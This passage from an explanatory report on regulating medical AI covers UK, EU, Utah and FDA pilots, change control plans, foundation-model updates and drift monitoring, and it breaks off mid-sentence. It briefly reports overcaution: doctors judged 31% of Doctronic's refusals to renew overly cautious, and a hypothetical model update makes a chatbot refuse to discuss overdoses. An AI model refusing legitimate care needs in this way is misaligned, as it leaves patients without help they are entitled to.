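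Even so, about 39% of real notes contained material outside the product's intended purpose without guardrails, and 20% did with them. A company relying on its offline tests could have started selling the product believing it had solved a problem that still affected one note in five. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* cautions that the companies ran and analysed these tests themselves. That is less of a concern here, since TORTUS had little reason to exaggerate the guardrails' failure.

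The Airlock also raised doubts about relying permanently on human checks. TORTUS achieved a precision of 98.9% in real use, and workshop participants expected users to check such a reliable product less carefully over time. The second step of a release can therefore become partial autonomy without anyone deciding that it should. To detect this, the MHRA suggests tracking how long users spend on a review and how much they edit. Another Airlock participant, the maker of a skin cancer tool called DeepX AI, explored reducing the checks deliberately, under a plan approved in advance in which clinicians would confirm a smaller share of the outputs at each stage.

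The MHRA's *AI Airlock* page reports that a separate Airlock for AI in mental health opened to applicants on 23 November 2026.

### Sandboxes and real-world testing in the EU

The AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one sandbox, and the 2026 amendment postponed the deadline by a year to August 2027. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not face administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any harm it causes.

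Article 60 allows tests on real people outside a sandbox. It originally covered only the sensitive uses in Annex III, but the amendment extended it to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The provider must submit a test plan to the national authority, register the test and generally obtain people's informed consent. Qualified staff must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. A test may last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more.

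These conditions suit the step in which a person checks every output. They are harder to meet under partial autonomy, because nobody can fully reverse a dose that a patient has already taken. The time limit also rules out some kinds of evidence. A one-year test of breast-screening software would end before most of the missed cancers had been found, so the provider would need to keep following the women after the test ended.

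### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has gone further than the UK or the EU by letting companies work towards prescribing without a doctor's prior approval. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah has waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

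The first company, Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, none of them controlled substances. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks the prescription against a national database, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and either recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases and names measures for each, including the software's agreement with doctors, but sets no passing scores. Later agreements are stricter. The terms below come from the draft agreement, the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* and, for Legion Health, TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

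| Company and task | Doctors approve each prescription in advance | What opens the next phase | Checks after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs | State approval | All of the next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health, psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Over 98% agreement with doctors | All of the next 1,000, with over 99% agreement, then monthly samples |
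| Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions | Two doctors, for hundreds of cases | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", such as pregnancy | Weekly reviews, then at least 10% a month |

Doctronic's first gate originally opened after 250 cases in total. Requiring 250 in each group of drugs is an improvement, because how the system handles blood pressure renewals is weak evidence of how it handles antidepressants.

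Each stage still requires only a small number of cases. After 250 cases without a serious error, the serious error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or about 12 errors among the next 1,000 patients, and doctors would review those patients' renewals only after the pharmacy had received them. If that phase also produced no serious errors, the upper limit would fall to 0.24%. If Doctronic then renewed 5,000 prescriptions a month, up to 12 a month could be seriously wrong, and a 5–10% sample would contain about one of them.

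In Doctronic's first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. Doctors considered 31% of the software's decisions not to renew overly cautious.

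The 91% figure would fail Legion's first gate, although a request for more information doesn't necessarily mean there was an error. The 97% figure uses a lenient standard, since only one of two doctors had to approve, and the doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has started an independent review. Seven months into the pilot, doctors were still approving every renewal in advance, so the state had at least not widened the permission automatically.

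About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found possible weaknesses. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

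The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members called for an immediate suspension. The state refused because a doctor was reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good answer for the first phase, but the board was mainly concerned about what would happen when advance review ended.

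The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone can't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. It adds that a renewal request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The first point is persuasive because the reviewing doctors judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about dizziness, the doctor might approve the renewal without knowing that the patient had been falling. A better test for moving to the next stage would have doctors interview some patients independently and would track hospital admissions among all patients.

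Doctronic replies that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and that patients who can't get a renewal may go without their medicine. If so, the software could miss some problems and still be safer than current practice. Testing whether it is safer requires a comparison with patients who renew in the usual way, which agreement rates don't provide.

The state can end any pilot at any time. In the acne pilot and others that involve new treatment, the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every case. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that August AI had also joined the programme by October 2026.

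### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The FDA is trying early release nationally through its TEMPO pilot. It does not intend to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, for selected digital devices that help people manage chronic diseases. The devices must be for use in care that a new Medicare payment programme is expected to cover, and their makers collect and report performance data. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) names the first participant, a glucose-monitoring programme from Dexcom, and states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for the uses in the pilot.

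TEMPO limits the number of companies and the setting, which makes it easier to stop if something goes wrong. But people who sign up for glucose monitoring may already have decided to eat better, so data from users alone may not show whether the monitoring works.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper raises a similar trade for generative AI, with less certainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists three possible kinds of monitoring: repeating the original tests, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for declining performance. The FDA says the paper does not address whether it would need new legal powers. The agency received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

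The case for earlier release is that some faults appear only in real use, as the TORTUS results suggest. More testing before sale would delay a useful product without necessarily finding those faults. The danger is that once the product is on sale, the maker has less reason to produce the evidence it promised.

### The record of accelerated drug approval

The FDA has approved some drugs in stages since 1992. Under accelerated approval, it can approve a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm that patients benefit.

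Many of these trials were late. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general reported that 104 of the 278 drug applications approved this way had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of the 104 had missed the original completion date for at least one trial. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in 2024 that only 20 of 46 cancer uses with more than five years of follow-up had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life.

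Withdrawing a drug could take years even after a trial had failed. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births. A large trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the company contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

Accelerated approval gave some patients effective drugs years earlier than they would otherwise have had them, so this record doesn't prove it was a mistake. But the record does suggest that a promise of later evidence is weak if the product stays on sale by default. AI carries a similar risk. Agreement with doctors in Utah, like tumour shrinkage in cancer trials, is quick to measure but may not predict better health.

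### Deadlines and automatic expiry

Supporters of early release can reply that the drug bargain was badly enforced and that better rules would fix it. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and gave it a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. A stronger rule would make permission expire on a set date unless the maker had produced the promised evidence. Under that rule, Makena's maker would have had to persuade the FDA to keep the drug on sale, whereas the FDA had to make the case for removing it.

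Utah's pilots already run in stages. An agreement lasts up to 12 months and the state may extend it twice, so a company has at most three years. Doctronic's first term ran to October 2026, and the state had to decide again before the pilot could continue.

Even when an approval expires automatically, renewing it can become a formality. The EU's conditional authorisations for medicines last one year, and in the first ten years of the scheme the EU granted 30 and revoked or suspended none. Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, received one in 2014 and kept it until 2025, when the European Commission declined to renew it because later studies had not confirmed that it worked. Regulators find it hard to withdraw a treatment from patients who have no alternative.

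A clinic that has dismissed the staff who handled renewals would put similar pressure on a regulator to extend an AI system's permission. The regulator could reduce that pressure by capping the number of users until the evidence is available and requiring clinics to keep another way of doing the work. It should also set the pass mark at the start, so the company can't argue later that a disappointing result is good enough.

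The permission must last long enough for people to discover errors. Many harmful prescription renewals would lead to side effects or hospital visits within months, so a one-year term could produce useful evidence. But a one-year permission for breast-screening software would come up for renewal before anyone knew how many cancers the software had missed. For such software, a regulator should require strong evidence of accuracy before general release, no matter how good the monitoring plan is.

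## Approving changes to a released system

The evidence gathered before release applies to one version of a product, and an update can make it obsolete. Retraining a model is harder to check than an ordinary software fix. When a programmer corrects a line of code, engineers can trace which functions use it and retest those. Retraining may adjust every weight in the model, so a model that learns to read images from a new scanner may become worse at reading images from an old one. The maker can find this out only by testing the model on images from both.

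Not every update needs a full new application, so regulators need a rule for deciding which changes are large enough to count.

### When a changed device needs a new application

In the United States, the maker of a 510(k) device first decides whether a change requires a new filing. It must file again if the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if the intended use changes in a major way. For smaller changes, it keeps a record of its reasoning for inspectors. Even an improvement can be significant. For example, raising a tool's sensitivity from 85% to 95% greatly affects its effectiveness, so the maker may need permission to sell the updated version.

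A predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device, removes some of that delay. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and, according to Covington, accepted the first plans as early as 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorised them. The agency's current final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), covers devices on the 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval routes.

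### The three parts of a change control plan

The plan begins by describing the modifications. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the previous version of the guidance, calls for a detailed description of specific, planned changes. "Retrain the model to read images from one more type of scanner" could qualify, but "improve the model" is too vague for a reviewer to judge what might go wrong. The modifications should normally keep the device within its existing intended use.

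The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. A legal summary of the 2025 guidance co-written by Josh Yoo lists its four components:

- data management, such as where new images will come from and who will label them
- retraining, including which parts of the model may change
- performance evaluation, with the tests and the results that count as a pass
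- update procedures, such as how the new version reaches users and what they learn about it

The protocol may also need to cover cybersecurity, and the plan may need to include proposed changes to the product's label. The maker has to link every change in the description to the methods in the protocol, so that every planned change has a test.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks. It should cover the combined effect of the changes as well as the effect of each one. For example, one update might lower the alert threshold, and another might extend the system to patients for whom it raises more false alarms. Even if each update is acceptable alone, together they could send radiologists more alerts than they can handle.

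If an update fails its tests, the maker can't release it under the plan. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules and may need a new application. But if an update passes, the maker can release it without first sending the FDA the results. The FDA has approved a method and relies on the maker to apply it honestly. Inspectors can read the records later, but by then many patients may have been treated with the new version.

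### Substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act's equivalent is "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change to a released system is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after such a change. Article 43 exempts changes to a continuously learning system if the provider specified them in advance and documented them.

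This resembles the American plan, but the Act gives much less detail on how to test a planned change. It sets no numerical thresholds, so a provider whose system's sensitivity falls from 92% to 89% has to judge for itself whether the change affects compliance. For most Annex III uses, the provider also does its own conformity assessment, so finding that a change is substantial leads only to another self-assessment.

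The rule also covers changes made by a deployer. Under Article 25, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that these provisions depend on an unstated view of when a changed system is still the same system. He imagines software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease that mainly affects older people, the provider retrains the software every night for about a month, adds constraints meant to treat age groups more fairly, and changes how the software explains its outputs. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

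Under Ferrario's test, a system remains the same system if it keeps its function, its list of commitments (accuracy, fairness, explainability and so on), and the degree to which it meets them. The triage software still sorts patients, but its commitments have changed, so it is now a different system unless the provider planned for those changes in advance.

The test detects changes that don't show up in an accuracy figure. Its third part is weaker because, read literally, it would make every improved version a new system. Ferrario also proposes combining the commitments into a single level, but that level could stay constant while older patients did worse and younger ones did better. Any practical version of the test needs a separate limit for each commitment and for each important group of patients.

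He also asks when two copies in use at the same time count as the same system, and finds that the Act has no test of its own for this. In his example, the provider has licensed the system to twelve hospitals. If engineers at each hospital modify their copy, a safety test at the first may be weak evidence about the copies at the other eleven.

### Retraining a chest X-ray tool for a new scanner

Suppose a tool flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that radiologists read those images first. It catches 92% of cases on the scanners it was designed for, and 40 hospitals use it. Some of them are buying a portable scanner, on which it catches only 78%. The maker's authorised plan allows it to retrain the model on images from the new scanner, provided that the result meets set limits on sensitivity. (The plan would set limits on specificity too.)

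The maker tests both versions on the same 1,200 X-rays of collapsed lungs, none of which it used in training.

| Group | Cases | Authorised version catches | Retrained version catches | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | 400 | 312 (78%) | 364 (91%) | 88% | Pass |
| Existing scanners, all patients | 800 | 736 (92%) | 732 (91.5%) | 90% | Pass |
| Existing scanners, patients over 75 | 200 | 180 (90%) | 166 (83%) | 87% | Fail |

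Overall sensitivity has risen from 87% to 91%, so a plan with only an overall limit would have allowed the update. Even on the existing scanners, overall sensitivity has barely changed, because gains among younger patients nearly offset the losses among older ones. The new training images probably came mostly from younger people, which would explain the difference.

The update fails because the 83% figure is below the limit the plan set in advance, even though the true value could be above it. The maker might object that 200 cases is a small sample, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points. Because both versions read the same images, comparing their results case by case can detect smaller differences. Suppose the old version caught 20 cases that the new one missed, and the new one caught 6 that the old one missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur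 less than 1% of the time.

The maker adds more images of older patients to the training data and retrains the model. It also needs new test images, because its engineers now know which cases the model got wrong. The retrained model passes the second test, and the maker releases it to three hospitals first.

Within two days, the share of X-rays the tool flags at one of the hospitals rises from 6% to 11%. The plan requires a rollback to the previous version if the share exceeds 9%. Engineers later find that the hospital's portable scanner sharpens images in a way that was absent from the training data.

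The maker can roll back only if it kept the old model file, alert threshold and image-processing code, and checked that they still work with the hospital's current systems. The old version never met the limit for the new scanner, so radiologists have to read that scanner's images without the tool until the maker fixes the problem. A rollback also can't correct decisions that staff have already made, so they need to recheck the images that the faulty version cleared. They can identify those images only if the software recorded which version processed each one.

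### Small losses that add up

The plan above uses fixed limits. A maker might instead compare each update with the previous version, and allow a loss of up to 1 percentage point of sensitivity in exchange for some other benefit, such as fewer false alarms. Every update could then pass while the product became much worse. If each update lost a full point, sensitivity would fall from 92% to 87% after five updates and to 82% after ten.

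The individual losses are also hard to detect. With 1,200 cases, the margin of error on a sensitivity of 92% is about 1.5 points, so a one-point loss could easily be due to chance. If these losses added up to ten points, the decline would be obvious only to someone who compared the latest version with the first.

Any definition of identity that allows some tolerance has the same problem. If version 2 is nearly the same as version 1, and version 3 is nearly the same as version 2, version 3 may differ noticeably from version 1.

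The remedy is to compare every update with the version the regulator reviewed, as well as with the latest one, and to limit the total loss in performance across updates. Old test results aren't enough because patients and scanners change, so the maker should keep the original version and run it on the same new images as the update. The 2022 law on change control plans includes a related safeguard. A company that uses another device as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA authorised, not a version since changed under a plan.

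### When another company changes the model

The maker in the X-ray example decides when to retrain, but a company that builds a symptom chatbot on someone else's foundation model may not have that choice. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA distinguishes updates by the device maker, continuing changes in a model, and updates by an outside model developer, according to Arnold & Porter. An outside developer might make its model more cautious, so that it refuses to discuss overdoses. That could suit most of its customers but be dangerous in a chatbot that is supposed to send overdose patients to hospital.

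Lenz points out that existing quality rules require new verification when a design changes, but a generative AI product may change continuously, or its performance may drift, without any distinct modification to trigger it. The FDA is considering responses to such changes that range from a note in the maker's quality records to authorisation before the change takes effect.

The simplest protection is version pinning, in which the device maker's software requests a dated version of the model and the developer agrees not to replace it. But a pinned model can still behave differently if the developer changes the safety filters around it or the way it runs on its servers. Developers also retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones. If a developer gives six months' notice and the device maker needs three months to test a replacement, about three months remain for approval. The FDA's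 target for a 510(k) decision is 90 days, not counting the time the maker takes to answer questions, so the developer could retire the chatbot's model before the FDA approves the replacement.

If a maker runs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers, no provider can force it to retire the model. The maker also controls every update, and an assessor can check the model file's digital fingerprint to confirm that the file hasn't changed. But the maker takes on the security and running costs, and may have to accept a less capable model.

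### Testing for unannounced changes

Regression tests repeat earlier tests to check that what used to work still works. Innolitics proposed running them every night to detect when a cloud company changes a model without warning, and asked the FDA in October 2024 whether that would be enough.

How well nightly testing detects an unannounced change depends on how common the failures are. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of 1,000 test conversations, and a change raises this to 1 in 100. The maker runs 300 simulated conversations each night and investigates if two or more go wrong. It would notice the change on the first night about 80% of the time, and would have a false alarm about once a month. A test of this size would almost never detect a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Even when the test detects a change, patients may already have used the changed chatbot for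 most of a day.

It is therefore better for a contract to require the developer to give notice of changes than for the device maker to try to detect them. A good contract would require the developer to announce changes to the model and its filters in advance, give the device maker early access for side-by-side tests, and keep the old version available until those tests are finished. Covington reports that the FDA has asked which contracts and technical controls could serve this purpose. A small medical company may have little power to get these terms from a developer with millions of other customers.

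A change control plan could in principle cover a new foundation model, and Innolitics compares such plans to having the tests approved in advance. But the device maker can't describe in detail how another company will change its model next year, so the plan would in effect have to allow any successor that passes the tests. That is reasonable for a product like UpDoc, whose fixed protocol limits what the language model can do. It is riskier for an open-ended chatbot, because a new model may fail in ways that tests written for the old one don't cover.

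### Voluntary master files

The FDA has also proposed letting model developers voluntarily submit a confidential master file with information they don't want to share with their customers. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, the contents the FDA has in mind include the model's architecture, the origins of its training data, known failures in health care, results for subgroups, and commitments to give notice of updates.

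Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in MedTech Dive, compares the proposal to drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can show the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company. FDA rules also require the holder of such a file, called a drug master file, to tell the companies that rely on it about any changes. The proposal lacks a similar duty for foundation model files, and it would need one because a description of last year's model could mislead a reviewer about this year's.

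Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to prove their own products safe. Confidentiality also limits the file's value to device makers, because their hazard analyses can't cover failures they aren't allowed to read about. Developers may not take part, and the FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. Developers might gain business if device makers choose models whose files make approval easier, but medical devices may be too small a market to matter to a large developer.

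### Flexibility or fresh review

The FDA had received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper by the time RAPS published *GenAI*, a report on the competing advice in them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), filed on 19 October, argues that requirements should rise gradually with risk. If a small difference in how a maker describes a product leads to a much heavier burden, the Chamber expects companies to design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. The Chamber is discussing the FDA's risk matrix, but its argument also applies to updates. A maker that needs a new application only for large changes has a reason to divide a large change into small ones.

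Other industry groups had already argued that the FDA has the tools it needs. CTA, a technology trade association, urged the agency to try existing frameworks, including change control plans, before writing new ones for generative AI. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, told the FDA that the agency's quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for validation and surveillance, according to MedTech Dive. The strongest practical argument on this side is that review delays urgent fixes. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice about a drug interaction, patients are safer if it is fixed the next day than if they have to wait three months for a reviewed fix.

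Hospitals and patient groups are less confident in the existing rules. The American Hospital Association told the FDA in a letter that existing device frameworks don't fully account for bias, invented content and drift. The National Health Council, which represents patient organisations, supports change control plans but says additional mechanisms are needed. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups, in the autumn comments, asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for how these devices perform, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. Their argument is persuasive for updates, since a hospital may not know that a model has changed. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but that in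 her experience "that's not always happening".

The case for fresh review is that a maker who wants to release an update is a poor judge of whether the old tests still cover it. An independent reviewer might ask what the new model can do that the old one could not. Independent review matters most when an update adds abilities, such as when a chatbot that suggested medical tests begins to order them. Such an update should need a new application however well it scores. Retraining for another scanner suits a plan approved in advance much better, because the task stays the same and the maker can measure the likely failures.

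Replacing a foundation model falls between the two. The FDA could require the maker to submit results comparing the old and new models before the switch, then take up to 30 days to object, as it already can for some manufacturing changes to Class III devices. The maker could release urgent safety fixes immediately and submit the results afterward. The maker would need the old model to remain available during those 30 days, which the FDA can't guarantee unless the model's developer has agreed to it.

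The FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include finalising its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life and publishing a draft on generative AI, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

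## Monitoring performance in use

A model can become less accurate through drift even if nobody updates it. A change control plan doesn't catch this because there is no new version to test. Somebody has to keep comparing the system's outputs with patient outcomes, and decide in advance how bad the results must be before they step in. The University of Maryland's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that no standardised tools or datasets for this work exist yet, so each organisation has to write much of its own plan.

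### Writing a monitoring plan

Suppose a hospital uses software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans and moves suspected cases to the front of the radiologists' queue. A monitoring plan first lists what to record. PACS-AI, an open platform for running imaging models inside hospitals, logs the inputs, outputs, time, model version and clinician's interaction at every use, according to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026). Without the model version in the log, the hospital couldn't tell whether a run of missed bleeds began with an update.

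The plan then specifies the ground truth and how long it takes to become available. For brain bleeds, the hospital can use the radiologist's final report, which is usually ready within hours or days. For breast screening, it may have to wait two years. The hospital has to keep its logs at least that long, or it will learn of a missed cancer after deleting the record of what the software did. The AI Act's minimum for deployers of high-risk systems is six months, although the Act requires the period to suit the system's purpose.

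The rest of the plan says what triggers a review and who acts. The hospital's version might look like this.

| Check | Result available | Trigger | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner model and settings | Immediately | A scanner or setting that nobody has tested | Imaging manager turns the tool off for that scanner |
| Share of scans flagged | Weekly | Two weeks outside the usual range | Imaging manager looks for a technical cause and calls the maker |
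| Sensitivity, judged by radiologists' reports | Within a week | A control chart crosses its limit | Head of radiology decides whether to suspend the tool |
| Second reading of a random sample of cleared scans | Monthly | A missed bleed that delayed treatment | Head of radiology decides, and the maker investigates |

Marcus Schabacker, who runs the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that hospitals should decide who has authority over an AI tool before they introduce it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), which reported his remarks, distinguishes between overriding the tool in one case, suspending it across a unit and bringing it back into use. The radiologist on duty at 3 a.m. needs to be able to override the tool in a single case without asking anyone. Only someone who has seen evidence that the fault is gone should be able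 to bring the tool back. The plan also needs to cover the period when the tool is suspended and urgent scans no longer move to the front of the queue automatically.

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers track drift and the system's stability, while the organisations that adopt a product monitor its effects on workflow and on users' safety. This split matches what each side can observe, but it doesn't assign accuracy to either. Measuring accuracy requires patients' outcomes, which the hospital has, and statisticians, who usually work for the developer. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) observes that some vendors don't monitor local performance at all and that the rest do so incompletely. A purchase contract should therefore specify who calculates sensitivity and require the other side to supply the data.

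### Drift in inputs, outputs and accuracy

Changes in a system's inputs are the quickest to detect, because nobody has to wait for an outcome. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to choose which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. In mid-2023 its monitoring software detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that the team reran the model with and without a correction for the shift, and notes that the same change in a more important input could have altered patients' risk scores.

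The Clalit case also shows that many of the changes input monitoring detects make little difference. A hospital that investigates every one will soon start ignoring them. Input monitoring can also miss a serious problem. If a new drug halves the risk of a complication, patients' records may look much the same while the model's predictions of that risk become far too high.

Output drift is a change in what the system produces, such as the share of patients it flags. It is just as quick to measure, and it led to the rollback of the imaginary chest X-ray tool in the previous section. But the share flagged can stay the same while accuracy falls, because extra false alarms can offset extra missed cases. The cancer detector in the first section flagged 135 of 1,000 people, 90 of them correctly. If it later caught only 80 of the 100 cancers and raised 55 false alarms instead of 45, it would still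 flag 135 people. A hospital tracking only that number would not notice that the detector was missing twice as many cancers.

Measuring accuracy directly would reveal the extra missed cancers, but only once ground truth arrived. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested monitors with and without ground truth on simulated data. The share of the model's flags that were right fell from 78% to below 70%, and none of the monitors without ground truth gave a reliable warning. A monitor with immediate ground truth raised an alarm soon after the decline began. With delays of months or years, which the paper considers realistic in mental health, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended. The paper promotes a method of finding such weaknesses before release, and a single simulation can't show how often they occur in hospitals. The simulation does show that stable inputs and outputs don't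 prove that accuracy is stable.

Even a direct measure of accuracy can miss a decline in one group of patients, such as the drop in the X-ray tool's accuracy for people over 75. A hospital may have too few cases to check every group separately, which is one reason to share data with other hospitals.

### Stand-ins for ground truth

Radiologists don't have time to read every scan twice to grade the software, so researchers have tried using language models to extract the diagnosis from radiologists' written reports. The multi-agent study tested this approach on a commercial brain-bleed tool, using several open-source models together because individual models had varied in how well they extracted diagnoses. In September 2026 the FDA awarded a $1.29 million contract for a related idea, a "jury" of language models that grades AI-written radiology reports, to be tested on a million examinations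 (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*).

When a disease is uncommon, small errors by the language model used as the grader can badly distort the measured sensitivity. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the tool catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other scans. The grader correctly identifies all 50 bleeds from the reports, but it also counts 2% of the other 950 reports as bleeds, perhaps because they mention an old bleed that has healed. That adds 19 false cases, of which the tool flagged only about one. The measured sensitivity is therefore 46 out of 69, or 67%, although the true figure is 90%.

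The hospital can correct most of this with little work. A radiologist rechecks the 23 scans on which the language model reported a bleed and the tool did not, and finds that the language model was wrong on 18. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a similar system for imaging AI, in which local staff inspect the disagreements.

Comparing the tool's output with the radiologist's report can't reveal a bleed that both missed. The report also isn't independent if the radiologist saw the tool's output before writing it, which may happen. The hospital's plan therefore has a second radiologist read a random sample of cleared scans. This radiologist should see neither the tool's output nor the first report.

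The language model used as the grader can change as well. If its company updates it, the tool's measured accuracy may rise or fall even though the tool hasn't changed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the grader regularly re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. A change in those scores suggests that the grader has changed. Clinicians also need to label new cases, because the old ones can't show whether the grader is still reliable on today's patients.

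### When using the system changes the evidence

Many medical models predict something that doctors then try to prevent. If they succeed, the prediction looks wrong.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to return to hospital within 30 days, and 40 of them would return without extra care. The hospital gives all 100 a follow-up appointment, which prevents half of those returns. Only 20 patients come back, so the model appears to be right 20% of the time instead of 40%. If only half the flagged patients had received an appointment, the figure would have been 30%. A monitoring system could therefore raise an alarm because more doctors had started to act on the model's predictions. If the maker then retrained the model on these records, it would rate such patients as low risk, and the hospital might stop giving them the appointments that kept them well.

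Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), researchers at the FDA and the University of California, San Francisco, analyse a model of this kind in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. They point out that the bias can also make the model look more accurate than it is. A doctor in the emergency department may be more likely to readmit a patient because the model has labelled that patient high-risk, and the readmission then counts as a correct prediction.

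Diagnostic software can determine who gets the biopsy that would reveal a cancer. If a hospital biopsies only the patients the software flags, the hospital's records will show a sensitivity of 100% even if the software misses cancers.

For diagnosis, the remedy is to check a random sample of the patients the system cleared. A second reading or another scan may be acceptable, though a biopsy would not be. The cancer detector in the first section cleared 865 people, of whom 10 had cancer, so checking 100 of them at random would find about one. Evaluators can find more missed cancers for the same effort by choosing more patients whose scores fell just below the alert threshold. They then have to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling, and every cleared patient must have some chance of selection.

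A random check doesn't solve the readmission problem, because the appointment has already changed the outcome. The most direct remedy is to withhold the alert for a few randomly chosen patients, give them the usual care, and see how many are readmitted. With 100 such patients, the hospital could estimate a readmission rate of 40% to within about 10 percentage points. *Operationalizing Responsible AI* warns that ethical, regulatory and clinical concerns can rule this out. Withholding an alert known to save lives would be very hard to justify. Withholding is easiest to defend when nobody yet knows whether the alert helps, or when the hospital has too few appointments for all the flagged patients.

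Otherwise, statisticians can use causal adjustment, which compares patients who received the appointment with similar patients who didn't. This requires records of why staff gave or skipped appointments. If nurses skip appointments for patients with family at home and nobody writes that down, the two groups will differ in a way the statisticians can't correct. The method also requires some untreated patients at every level of risk. If the hospital follows up everyone above a 30% risk, it has no untreated patients to compare them with.

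*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes a method that partly avoids these demands. The method checks whether predicted risks match outcomes among similar patients, instead of measuring average accuracy. The paper shows that this check doesn't need to account for the effect of treatment if the bias in who gets treated stays constant over time. Roughly, a constant bias makes the model look equally wrong every month, so a change can still be detected. The assumption of constant bias is doubtful soon after release, when doctors are still deciding how much to trust the model.

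### A control chart for falling sensitivity

Once a hospital has a reliable count of catches and misses, it needs a rule for telling a real decline from chance variation. A control chart plots a running score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a limit. One type, the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, suits small, lasting changes because it adds up evidence from one case to the next.

Suppose a tool's sensitivity was 90% at release, and the hospital wants to know if it falls to 80%. For each patient who turns out to have the disease, the hospital adds a number to the score:

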